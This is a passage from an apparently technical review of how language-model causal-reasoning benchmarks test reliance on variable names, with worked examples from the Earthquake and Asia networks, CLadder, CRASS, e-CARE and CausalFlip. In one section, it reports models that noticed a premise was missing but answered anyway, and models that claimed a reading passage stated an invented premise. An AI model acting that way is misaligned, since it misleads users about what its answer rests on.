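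The exclusion rule should therefore cover any permutation whose relabelled graph is Markov equivalent to the original. This excludes no additional permutations in the full Earthquake network, because no other graph is Markov equivalent to it.

### Clues in the order of columns and numbers

Column order can reveal the answer even after the variable names are permuted. The Earthquake variables usually appear with causes before effects: Burglary, Earthquake, Alarm, JohnCalls, MaryCalls. A crude rule that draws an arrow from every column to every later column predicts ten arrows, including all four correct ones, for a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. Permuting the headings doesn't change this score, because the data stay in place and the gold graph still links the same columns.

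Shuffling the columns, and moving each heading with its column, removes the clue in the column order. Each true arrow is then equally likely to point to an earlier or a later column, and the rule's average F1 falls to 0.29. Dong and colleagues randomise the column order in every condition, including the one with original names, so column order can't explain a difference between conditions.

Numbered placeholders can also hint at which variables are causes. A program that generates a random causal graph often adds the causes first, and if it numbers the variables as it goes, X0 will tend to be a cause of X5 and never an effect of it. Dai and colleagues, who generate training problems for models, shuffle the labels after building each graph. When they turn a problem into computer code, they also give the variables in some programs shuffled generic names such as "var_14".

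Caliper instead numbers variables in the order they are mentioned, so in the coffee example the effect is X1 and the cause is X2. Within a single question, the numbers add no clue, since the text already shows which variable comes first. But Joshi and colleagues found that models learn to treat order of mention as causal order, and in training data the numbers could strengthen that tendency. Drawing the numbers at random for each question would avoid this.

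### When the answer depends on the nouns

The invariance condition is much harder to defend for commonsense questions. Yu and Zhou also used two multiple-choice datasets, CRASS, which has 274 questions about counterfactuals, and e-CARE, which is larger and covers everyday causes and effects. Neither includes a causal model or a list of variables, so the researchers used a program to identify every noun and replaced each one with a consistent placeholder throughout the premise, question and options. They left verbs and connecting words in place and argue that this preserves the relation between the premise and the options.

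Replacing nouns with symbols sometimes leaves the problem unchanged, but the answer may depend on a fact about what a noun names. Suppose a man drops a glass on the floor, and the options are that the glass breaks or that it bounces. After the replacement, an X1 drops an X2 on the X3, and the X2 could be a rubber ball. Even someone who reasoned perfectly about causes would have to guess.

A CLadder question is supposed to contain all the information needed to answer it. But the question about the glass relies on the reader knowing that glass is brittle, and the renaming removes the only word that makes that knowledge relevant. A fall in accuracy on such questions shows that the model was using the meanings of the nouns, as a good reasoner should.

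Yu and Zhou found that the more nouns they replaced, the more often models switched from a right answer to a wrong one. On e-CARE, the rate rose from 21% for questions with at most two replaced nouns to 37% for those with eight or more, although the first group contained only 15 questions. They interpret this as a loss of memorised associations. But replacing more nouns also removes more facts that a valid answer might need, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

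Yu later called the renaming "a genuine invariance of the task by construction" and used it on CLadder, CRASS and e-CARE. This is true of CLadder when the replacement works properly, but the way CRASS and e-CARE were built doesn't guarantee that renaming leaves the problem unchanged.

One remedy is to give the renamed questions to people and discard those they can't answer. Another is to add the missing fact to the premises, for example that X2 is brittle, so that the answer no longer depends on recognising the noun.

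## How to omit variables and recompute the correct answer

Renaming accidentally removed a needed fact from the question about the dropped glass. When a variable is omitted deliberately, someone has to work out whether the correct answer has changed, stayed the same or no longer exists. All three can happen in the Earthquake network.

| Removed item | Example | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
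| A variable in a data table | Delete the Alarm column and ask for the causal graph | A new graph over the other four variables |
| A premise the answer doesn't need | Ask how likely Mary is to phone if a technician sets off the alarm, without giving the burglary rate | Still 70% |
| A premise the answer needs | Ask the same question without giving the probability that Mary phones when the alarm sounds | Nobody can tell |

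Which premises an answer needs depends on the question. Once the technician has set off the alarm, the burglary rate doesn't affect what Mary does. But an owner who hears the alarm needs the burglary rate to judge whether there is a burglar.

### Marginalising a causal graph

Marginalisation means working out the distribution, or the graph, of the remaining variables once others are no longer observed. For the probabilities, it means adding up over the possible values of the missing variable:

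$$P(B,E,J,M) = \sum_{a \in \{0,1\}} P(B,E,A{=}a,J,M)$$

Instead of calculating this sum, someone building a test can generate records from the full network and then delete the Alarm column. The alarm has to stay in the program that generates the records because John and Mary respond to it.

The standard procedure for removing a variable V from the graph is latent projection, which goes back to Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl. It keeps every arrow between the remaining variables and replaces the connections that ran through V.

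- If V was a link in a chain, A → V → B, there is now a direct arrow A → B.
- If V was a common cause, A ← V → B, there is now a two-headed arrow A ↔ B, meaning that A and B share a cause outside the graph.
- If V was only a common effect, A → V ← B, nothing replaces it, and A and B stay unconnected.

When several variables are removed at once, the new graph has A → B if a chain of arrows leads from A to B through removed variables only. It has A ↔ B if a path between A and B passes only through removed variables, has arrowheads pointing into both A and B, and has no variable where two arrowheads meet.

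Removing Alarm therefore adds JohnCalls ↔ MaryCalls to the four arrows worked out earlier. The dependence this new arrow represents is large. During a burglary with no earthquake, Mary phones with probability 0.70 if John phones but only 0.44 if he doesn't, because his silence makes it more likely that the alarm failed.

An ordinary arrow from JohnCalls to MaryCalls would fit the records, but it would wrongly imply that persuading John to phone makes Mary phone. In some cases no ordinary arrow fits even the records. Suppose the table also shows whether John's telephone was ringing and whether Mary was playing loud music, and consider this part of the graph:

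Telephone → JohnCalls ← Alarm → MaryCalls ← Music

Without the Alarm column, the two calls are still correlated, so the graph must connect them. An arrow from JohnCalls to MaryCalls would mean that John's ringing telephone helps predict Mary's call, and the reverse arrow would mean that Mary's music helps predict John's call, but neither is true. Unless two effects cancel exactly, no ordinary causal graph over these four variables can produce this pattern. Thomas Richardson and Peter Spirtes developed a broader class, called ancestral graphs, partly because removing a variable from an ancestral graph always leaves another ancestral graph.

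Dong and colleagues update the correct graph to what they call "the marginalized structure over the remaining variables", but their F1 score counts only directed arrows, so it leaves out two-headed ones.

### Removing "either" from the Asia network

The Asia network, one of the four that Dong and colleagues use, is a larger example. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published it in 1988 as a simplified model of patients with shortness of breath. A visit to Asia (asia) raises the risk of tuberculosis (tub), and smoking (smoke) raises the risk of lung cancer (lung) and bronchitis (bronc). The variable "either" records whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. It affects the X-ray result (xray), and both it and bronchitis affect shortness of breath (dysp).

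Removing "either" deletes four of the eight arrows and creates four new ones. The entries in each row of this table don't correspond to one another.

| Unchanged | Deleted | New |
|---|---|---|
| asia → tub | tub → either | tub → xray |
| smoke → lung | lung → either | tub → dysp |
| smoke → bronc | either → xray | lung → xray |
| bronc → dysp | either → dysp | lung → dysp |

A model that recites the familiar list but leaves out the arrows to and from "either" returns only the four unchanged arrows. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

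The same reasoning works for removing any single variable. If $n$ familiar arrows remain and marginalisation adds $k$ new ordinary arrows, a reciting model scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{2n + k}$$

| Variable removed from Asia | Familiar arrows left | New ordinary arrows | F1 of a reciting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| asia or xray | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| smoke or dysp | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| tub, lung or bronc | 6 | 1 | 0.92 |
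| either | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

If the removed variable is chosen at random, the recitation baseline is 0.93. Shuffling the names of all eight variables at random would lower it to 0.14. So omitting a variable is a poor test for recitation unless that variable has both causes and effects, preferably several of each. This may be why strong untrained models lose so little F1 when Dong and colleagues omit variables.

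Latent projection also adds xray ↔ dysp, because "either" was a common cause of the two, but the eight ordinary arrows are a complete answer without it. "Either" has no randomness of its own, since it is true exactly when the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Anyone who knows whether a patient has each disease therefore also knows the value of "either", and learns nothing more about shortness of breath from the X-ray. The burglar alarm, by contrast, can fail or sound for no reason, and that randomness kept John's and Mary's calls correlated.

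Alarm and "either" each have two arrows in and two out, but only one of them leaves a real two-headed arrow when omitted. Whoever writes the answer key has to check the probabilities to tell which one.

### Removing "smoke"

Smoking does have to be replaced by a two-headed arrow, lung ↔ bronc. In the usual version of the network, half the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, and bronchitis affects 60% and 30%. Among patients with lung cancer, the share with bronchitis is

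$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.57$$

Bronchitis occurs in 57% of patients with lung cancer and 44% of patients without it. The shares differ because smoking also causes bronchitis, and ten out of eleven lung cancer patients smoke. If someone could give every patient lung cancer, or prevent it in all of them, 45% would have bronchitis either way, the same share as among all patients in the records. A graph with an arrow from lung to bronc would match the recorded 57% and 44%, but it would wrongly predict that the intervention changes how many patients have bronchitis.

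Smoking plays the same role here as wealth did in the example of chocolate and Nobel laureates. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (Zhu, He et al., 2024) describes a case in which an effective drug seems to lower the recovery rate because doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients.

An answer key with only ordinary arrows works poorly in this case because it leaves lung cancer and bronchitis unconnected. A model that detects their correlation and reports an arrow loses precision, while one that reproduces the remaining six arrows from memory, without using the data, gets a perfect score.

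### Leaving out premises that make no difference

Written questions usually state the probabilities, and omitting some of them may not change the answer. Dai and colleagues use such omissions to vary their training problems. For each causal model, their generator has a 50% chance of removing some of the probabilities that the question doesn't need.

One of their sample programs shows why a probability can be unnecessary. The question is about forcing a variable to 0 or 1. The program first draws that variable with a fair coin instead of its true probabilities, which doesn't affect the answer because the next line overwrites the result. Another program for the same causal model computes the difference that an observer would see, and it has to keep the true probabilities.

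It's easy to misjudge which premises matter. Dai and colleagues criticise a CLadder question in which jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and the probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt, and the gold answer is no. They object that the question gives no probabilities for yupt. But the question rules out unmentioned causal relationships, so jyka can only affect kwox through yupt. Since the overall effect is zero, at least to the nearest percentage point, the effect through yupt is too. The missing probabilities therefore aren't needed, and the gold answer looks right.

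Dai and colleagues also give an odder example from CaLM, another benchmark. Education affects job title and salary, and income affects job title. The question is whether people with a high income would have been more likely to have a low job title if their income had been low. The gold answer, −0.3546, is 0.3018 minus 0.6564, the two probabilities in the question. Dai and colleagues object that education affects both income and job title, so the answer also requires probabilities for education.

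The objection is right if "salary" and "income" mean the same thing, as most readers would assume. But the question lists them as separate variables and has no arrow from education to income, so read literally, nothing is missing and the gold answer is correct. Renaming the variables X2 and X4 would remove the objection, because it depends entirely on what the two words mean.

### Hidden information in question sets

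Some question sets hide information without working out whether the original answer still holds. In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) generated 10,617 questions from causal graphs of three to seven variables and altered them in several ways, such as hiding some variables' values or adding a hidden common cause. GPT-4 scored 62.8% on unaltered questions, 59.8% with values hidden and 54.0% with a hidden common cause. Their method, which has a language model write out a causal graph before answering, scored 80.7%, 76.2% and 73.5% respectively.

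The drops in accuracy are hard to interpret because the gold answers come from the original causal model. When a question can't be answered without a hidden value, a language model that correctly says so is marked wrong. Hiding a value that isn't needed shouldn't lower a good reasoner's accuracy.

Even Xu and Fu's illustration of an unaltered problem doesn't give enough information to determine the answer. Their prompt states that 70% of infected people take a medicine and that the medicine leads to recovery in 90% of cases, then asks how likely an infected person who takes it is to recover. The obvious answer, 90%, conflicts with their underlying model, which gives infected people only a 40% chance of recovery. If 90% of the infected people who took the medicine recovered, at least 63% of all infected people would recover. Treated as ordinary conditional probabilities, the model's figures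 only narrow the answer to between 51% and 57%. Because recovery has two causes, the model needs a probability of recovery for each combination of them.

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) calculate whether an answer exists. They give a model a story and a data table, let it run code, and ask it about causes and effects. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it.

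Leban and colleagues find the correct answer with software that checks whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the probabilities of the observed variables are enough to determine it. If it isn't, the correct response is to abstain. They treat poor measurement separately, replacing a variable's column with several noisy readings and supplying its true values for a few rows. This makes the effect harder to estimate but never changes whether it is identifiable.

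Leban and colleagues tested twelve models three times each. The models gave exactly the right graph for a story in 606 of 612 attempts, but were much worse at recognising what the graph implied. Models that answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 96.1% of the tasks marked simply right or wrong in an exam modelled on real studies and 90.4% in a harder exam. Gemma 4 26B did worst, with 59.2% and 47.4%. These pass rates include both correct abstentions and ordinary correct answers.

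The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because of a variable like the subsidy, which affects erosion only through irrigation. Economists call such a variable an instrument and often use one to estimate an effect despite a hidden common cause. This requires a further assumption, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every farm. The exam's rules don't allow such an assumption, so some of these errors may come from applying standard statistical practice anyway. Memory of familiar facts is a less likely explanation, since the results were stable when Leban and colleagues changed only the story and the variable names.

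### Answering when a needed premise is missing

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers removed information from causal questions until nobody could calculate the correct answer, so they expected accuracy to fall to 50%. In three versions of the test, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. In a related experiment, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers removed text that formal causal reasoning requires. The researchers conclude that the models were probably using shortcuts.

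That is plausible, but 50% is too strict a standard for a good reasoner who has to guess, because incomplete information can still favour one answer. Dai and colleagues found that, before filtering, subtracting one observed probability from another gave the exact answer to 73.5% of their randomly generated questions about the average effect of an intervention. A model could do this without seeing the causal graph and would often be right. This shortcut is also a sensible guess when the only choices are yes and no.

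A better test lets the model reply that the question has no answer. Leban and colleagues describe two causal benchmarks that allow this reply. CauGym includes questions for which the only accepted reply is LACK_CONDITION. CausalT5k penalises both unsupported answers and needless refusals, so a model can't get a perfect score by always refusing.

Instead of refusing, a model can also ask for the missing premise or answer conditionally. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses 274 human-checked reasoning problems with missing premises and gives these responses more credit than a generic refusal. If the prompt doesn't state how Mary responds to the alarm, a conditional answer might be that she phones with probability 0.70 if she responds to 70% of alarms.

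A model can notice that information is missing and still answer the question. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing premises. In about 20% of the failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should ask for more information, but then answered anyway.

In a similar arithmetic example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to calculate how much Jones earned from selling 14 items, but the problem didn't state the price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total couldn't be determined. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. That seems reasonable, because "given that" can introduce an assumption. Some models' answers about reading passages are harder to excuse, because they claimed that the passage itself stated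 the invented premise.

Causal questions can show whether a model fills a gap from memory. Arithmetic problems can't, because details such as Jones's prices aren't in anyone's training text. A researcher could take a question about smoking and lung cancer, remove a premise needed to answer it, and ask the question once with the familiar names and once with placeholders. The correct reply to both versions is that the answer can't be determined. If the model gives a definite answer more often when the question names smoking and lung cancer, it is probably supplying the missing premise from memory.

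## What renaming shows on written causal questions

Familiar names can also help a model when a question states all the premises needed to answer it. Most of the evidence comes from CLadder, the set of yes-or-no questions generated from causal models and published in 2023. Yu and Zhou recount that two models, both now long obsolete, originally scored 62% (GPT-4) and 44% (LLaMA, an early open model from Meta). Random guessing would score about 50%. The scores did not show whether GPT-4 reasoned better than LLaMA or had just learned more about subjects such as smoking and cancer.

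### Caliper's main results

To measure the renaming gap with Caliper, Yu and Zhou drew 500 questions from each of Pearl's three levels, all with everyday names, and gave the original and renamed versions to five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. They counted as the model's answer whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability as the first token of its reply, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning first. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

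| Level | Original names | Placeholders | Renaming gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |

Every model lost between 6.2 and 9.8 points on intervention questions after renaming. Nearly two-thirds of the loss came from questions about average effects, such as whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing, where accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou note that these questions most resemble claims a model could have memorised, such as "smoking causes cancer". The loss also varied by subject. It was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines, 16.7 for obesity and 12.1 for smoking, but the models did 8.8 points better on stories about water after renaming.

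They conclude that the models were relying on memorised associations, but the results fit this explanation only loosely. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five, lost 3.1 points on questions about average effects but 13.9 on questions about which background variables to adjust for, even though those questions don't resemble familiar claims. Stories about penguins tied for the second-largest gap (18.5 points), while stories about taxes had a slightly negative one, although people surely write more about the effects of taxes. With only 500 questions divided among many subjects, some subjects will have large gaps by chance.

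Yu and Zhou also cite the models' confidence as evidence against random disruption. On interventions, confidence fell two to five times as much on questions that went from right to wrong as on questions that stayed right. But random disruption could produce the same pattern. An answer usually flips because the model has shifted a long way from its original answer, and it often ends up only slightly favoring the new one. Flipped answers therefore tend to come with large falls in confidence, whatever caused the shift.

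### Scores with no room to fall

Yu and Zhou use the observational questions as a control. They argue that if placeholders simply made the text harder to read, accuracy should have fallen on these questions too. But accuracy on them started at 50.8%, less than one percentage point above chance, so it had almost no room to fall. Just over half of these questions ask about an overall probability, like the earlier one about zuph and uvzi, and few small models can do that arithmetic without writing anything down.

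Low starting accuracy also affects the comparison between interventions and counterfactuals. On interventions, the models began 11.8 points above chance and lost 7.6 of those points, or about 64%. On counterfactuals, they began 6 points above chance and lost 2.7, or about 45%. The two losses are much closer as shares of the starting advantage than in points.

The control that replaced invented words with placeholders has the same weakness. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to all of its intervention questions, Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance, so the control's near-zero gap does not show that the notation is harmless.

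Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" to 83% of the invented-word questions, but to only 58% when placeholders replaced those words. At least a quarter of its answers must have changed, even though the replacement removed no meaning. Its accuracy hardly changed because it was close to guessing both times, so accuracy didn't show that the notation affected its answers.

Yu's follow-up work also suggests that part of the gap comes from notation. On 200 CLadder questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 3.5 points with X1 and X2, 1.0 with "foo" and "bar", and 8.5 with "VAR_A" and "VAR_B", even though all three schemes remove the same meaning. With so few questions, differences this size could partly be chance.

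Yu also put placeholders into logic puzzles that ask for the order of a set of objects. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 90% to 89%. Knowing what the objects are shouldn't help to order them, so the smaller model's accuracy apparently fell even though the placeholders removed no useful information.

### What the original names contributed

One of Yu and Zhou's printed examples shows how a model can take its answer from variable names instead of the premises. Among patients not assigned a drug treatment, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the treatment, the figures are 76% and 8%. The model is asked whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "no" with 98.8% confidence, but answered "yes" with 55% confidence after the variables were renamed.

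The calculation behind the gold answer appears to treat the assignment as an instrument, like the irrigation subsidy in the earlier example. Assignment raises the share with low cholesterol by 5 points and lowers the share with a sister by 40. Dividing the first change by the second gives

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.71}{0.08 - 0.48} = -0.125$$

so having a sister would lower the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 points. This is valid only if the assignment affects cholesterol solely through having a sister. The printed question doesn't say so, and the names suggest the opposite, since a drug could easily affect cholesterol directly. The model probably answered "no" because sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol. This supports Yu and Zhou's view that it relied on the names, but it also means that the renamed question, as printed, doesn't contain enough information for a good reasoner to answer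 it.

In the earlier question about coffee and the ringing alarm, however, a remembered fact is unlikely to explain why the model correctly answered "yes" to the original version, because coffee doesn't normally set off alarms. The model probably failed after renaming because it couldn't connect the garbled question to the premises.

### Larger samples

Yu later measured the gap on 1,000 CLadder questions, which apparently mix all three of Pearl's levels. Yu's results should therefore be compared with Caliper's average over the levels, about 3.3 points for the five small models, rather than with the 7.6 points for interventions alone. The table gives the gaps in points for the three models in both sets of results.

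| Untrained model | Yu and Zhou, average of three levels | Yu, 1,000 questions | 95% interval for Yu's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −0.6 to 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 to 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 2.2 | −1.0 to 5.3 |

All three intervals include zero, as does the one for Qwen2.5-32B, whose gap was 1.0 point. In another evaluation of 1,000 questions, Yu found a gap of 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.2 that just excludes zero. The overall gap on CLadder is therefore probably small, and for most of the models it could be zero.

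That doesn't confirm the larger gap on interventions, but it doesn't refute it either, because that gap could shrink to about this size when mixed with questions that show no gap. The models also scored only 53% to 57% on the original questions in this sample, so their scores again had little room to fall.

Results from smaller samples vary much more. On 200 questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 8.0 points, while a related 1.5-billion-parameter model did about 9 points better with placeholders than with real names. This smallest model may just have shifted towards whichever of "yes" and "no" was correct more often, so the result is not good evidence that it reasons best without names.

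### Larger models and commonsense questions

Yu and Zhou also tested nine open models with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters. They ran tests on the two multiple-choice sets, CRASS and e-CARE, as well. The table gives the average gaps in points. The small-model figures for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question.

| Models | CLadder interventions | CRASS | e-CARE |
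|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.6 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| Large | 6.7 | 29.6 | 18.0 |

One large model, Hermes-3-405B, had no gap on CLadder but lost 33.2 points on CRASS. Yu and Zhou conclude that greater size doesn't remove the reliance on names. Their CLadder scores suggest another explanation. On the original intervention questions, the large models averaged only about two points more than the small ones (64.2% compared with 61.8%), despite being many times larger, perhaps because they too had to answer immediately. A person who had to answer without working anything out would also do badly and would lean on common sense.

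Across all three benchmarks, 39 of 40 comparisons showed a positive gap. Yu and Zhou calculate that the probability of this by chance is about 4 in 100 billion, treating the comparisons as 40 independent coin tosses. But the models answered the same questions, and three of the nine large models are successive versions of DeepSeek-V3, so the models are likely to make similar mistakes. The true probability must be much higher, though a gap that appears in nearly every model is still unlikely to be luck.

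Scores on CRASS and e-CARE fell too far to dismiss the change as noise, but the cause is uncertain because replacing every noun can remove facts that a valid answer needs, as with the dropped glass. The large models still averaged 62.0% on the renamed CRASS and 63.0% on the renamed e-CARE questions. To compare these scores with a perfect reasoner's, we would need to know how many of the renamed questions still have a determinable answer.

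Accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. Yu and Zhou scored each multiple-choice option by the average probability of its tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B got 32.9% on CRASS. The model tended to repeat one answer, which they call an intrinsic limitation of some models of this size. Yu later scored the same model on the same 274 questions by the first token of its answer, and it got about 84%, so the limitation more likely came from the scoring method than from the model. Renaming lowered accuracy by about 35 points under the new scoring, so the fall on CRASS doesn't depend on the original method.

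### Prompts that ask for explicit steps

If models struggle because they have to answer immediately, writing out the causal graph first might help. Yu and Zhou tested this by having the small models fill in a five-step form, including a list of arrows, the type of question and the intervention in $do$ notation. The gap on interventions shrank from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the original questions (from 62.6% to 57.2%) than on the renamed ones (from 55.6% to 53.4%).

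Results were worse still with CausalCoT, a four-step prompt from CLadder's creators. Average accuracy on the original questions was 30.9%, which Yu and Zhou describe as well below chance. That figure counts replies without a "yes" or "no" as wrong, and 48.1% of replies had neither. Yu and Zhou had limited replies to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which probably cut many of them off before the answer. If replies without an answer were equally common for the original and renamed questions, accuracy on the originals was about 60% among the remaining replies. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning step by step reduces the renaming gap.

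Showing the models five solved questions first reduced the average gap to 1.4 points, again mostly because smaller models got worse on the original questions. But with these examples, Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.2% of the renamed questions correctly, compared with 64.0% of the originals when asked directly. The examples all used familiar names, so they didn't teach it the new notation, and it could evidently handle placeholders better than its direct answers suggested. The examples may also have taught it simply to compare two of the stated probabilities, a shortcut that Dai and colleagues found works on many intervention questions.

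A more demanding method is to break the problem into steps that a model can hardly skip. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti et al., 2024) does this for Corr2Cause, a set of questions about which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. The variables are just letters. For example, if A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B, does A directly cause C?

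Their method, PC-SubQ, leads the model through the PC algorithm, a standard statistical procedure for causal discovery that assumes no hidden common causes.

1. Connect every pair of variables. Here that gives A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, or that become independent once other variables are known. This removes A–B.
3. Look for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If the pair became independent without taking that neighbour into account, point both arrows at the neighbour. This gives A → C ← B.
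4. Give a direction to any remaining line that would otherwise create a new v-structure. None remain here.

So the answer is yes, for the same reason that data can reveal Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake. Sgouritsa and colleagues split the procedure into eight smaller questions, each with its own worked examples, and pass little more than the answers from one question to the next.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. The main measure was therefore F1, calculated here over the claims a model judges valid, not over arrows. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, scored 0.30 with ordinary worked examples and 0.64 with PC-SubQ. PC-SubQ also had the highest F1 on the other four models, all now old. Accuracy was close to 100% with up to four variables and dropped with five or six.

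Sgouritsa and colleagues report that PC-SubQ is robust to renaming, but their test was narrow. They changed the letters in the worked examples and subquestions but not in the test questions. PaLM 2's score didn't fall, so the model wasn't just matching letters between the examples and the question. The test doesn't show that the method stops a model from relying on familiar names, because both the old and new letters were meaningless.

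They also tried two stories with real variables, one about paracetamol and empathy, and PaLM 2 solved both. Two stories are too few to settle the matter. A proper test would use many stories in which the familiar relation contradicts the listed correlations.

### Models that reason before answering

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Yu and Zhou measured its gap at 3.2 points on CLadder interventions, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. The large models that answered immediately had larger average gaps, at 6.7, 29.6 and 18.0 points respectively. Yu and Zhou conclude that reasoning reduces the reliance on names but doesn't remove it.

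About 20% of R1's answers were unreadable. The gaps stay positive whether those answers count as wrong or are excluded, but a gap of 3.2 points is small compared with the share of unreadable answers.

R1 is also an old model by now. The best evidence on newer models comes from Leban and colleagues, who found that results stayed stable when they changed only the story and the variable names. Their set-up, in which models could run code, differs from CLadder in too many ways to show whether the written reasoning, the code or the newer models explain the stability. But their finding does mean that Caliper's results, nearly all from immediate answers, shouldn't be taken as a measure of what current models can do when they can reason before answering.

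### Similar wording with the opposite answer

Whereas renaming changes a question's wording but not its answer, *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similarly worded questions that have opposite answers. Each pair concerns the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One question is whether higher umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other is whether the monsoon will cause an increase in both (yes).

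The researchers put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would always be wrong. Half of the pairs have the opposite pattern, to keep the form of the question from revealing the answer. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during a city's budget week, but budget week doesn't increase practice or speed.

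Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions about each kind of causal structure. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning steps gradually removed from the training error | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

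Training on answers alone probably taught the model very little. The paper attributes the poor results to the model's reliance on similar wording, but every test question has a near-copy in the training set with the opposite answer, so heavy reliance on wording should have pushed accuracy well below 50%. Accuracy instead stayed close to the untrained model's.

The large gains from training on reasoning steps are also hard to interpret. Every set of three events in the test also appears in training, where the reasoning steps describe how the events are related. In the umbrella example, the steps would include the fact that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams. The model could remember this and use it to answer the other question about the same events. Doing so takes more than copying an answer, but the gains don't show that the model could work out how events are related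 when it hasn't trained on them.

Wang and colleagues then inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and by 9 points for the one trained with gradual removal. They interpret the smaller fall as a sign that the second model relied less on surface wording. However, gradual removal starts with the earliest tokens, which here were the irrelevant passage. The second model may have lost less accuracy simply because it soon stopped being trained to reproduce that passage.

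CausalFlip can't show whether a model depends on variable names, because its questions give no premises and the names are the only source of information. Renaming the variables would make the questions impossible to answer, as it does with the question about the dropped glass.

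## What renaming shows when models infer causal graphs

Causal discovery avoids CausalFlip's problem because the prompt can include a table of records, and renaming the columns doesn't change the records. A model that can analyse data should therefore be able to infer the graph without relying on the names.

Dong and colleagues tested this before they trained a model of their own. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and three OpenAI models for the causal graph of the Asia network, which has eight variables and eight arrows. All four models are now superseded, and they had to read the records as text instead of running a program on them. The researchers varied three things:

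- the names, which were the originals, random strings such as 4NWS, or the originals shuffled among the columns
- the number of rows in the prompt (0, 50 or 200)
- whether the prompt also contained graphs that standard discovery algorithms had estimated from the data

The table gives the F1 scores without the algorithms' graphs.

| Model | Original names, no rows | Original, 200 rows | Random, no rows | Random, 200 rows | Permuted, no rows | Permuted, 200 rows |
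|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.554 | 0.351 | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.637 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.126 | 0.107 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.160 | 0.153 |

With the original names, o4-mini produced the exact graph without seeing any data. With random names and 200 rows of data, it scored 0.052. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on names and can't infer causal graphs from data patterns alone. The first claim is hard to dispute, since o4-mini had no data when it produced the exact graph. To judge the second, we need to know what a model would score if it ignored the rows.

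### What a reciting model would score

The recitation baseline for Earthquake came from counting all 120 arrangements of the names, but a formula gives it for any graph with $n$ variables and $e$ arrows. Shuffling the names at random makes each familiar arrow equally likely to land on any of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of columns, and $e$ of those pairs have a true arrow. The expected F1 is therefore

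$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{e}{n(n-1)}$$

This is 8/56, or 0.143, for Asia and 4/20, or 0.20, for Earthquake.

Dong and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it fits their results well. The next table compares the baseline with their scores for permuted names when the prompt included the algorithms' graphs.

| | Asia | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting model (calculated) | 0.143 | 0.200 |
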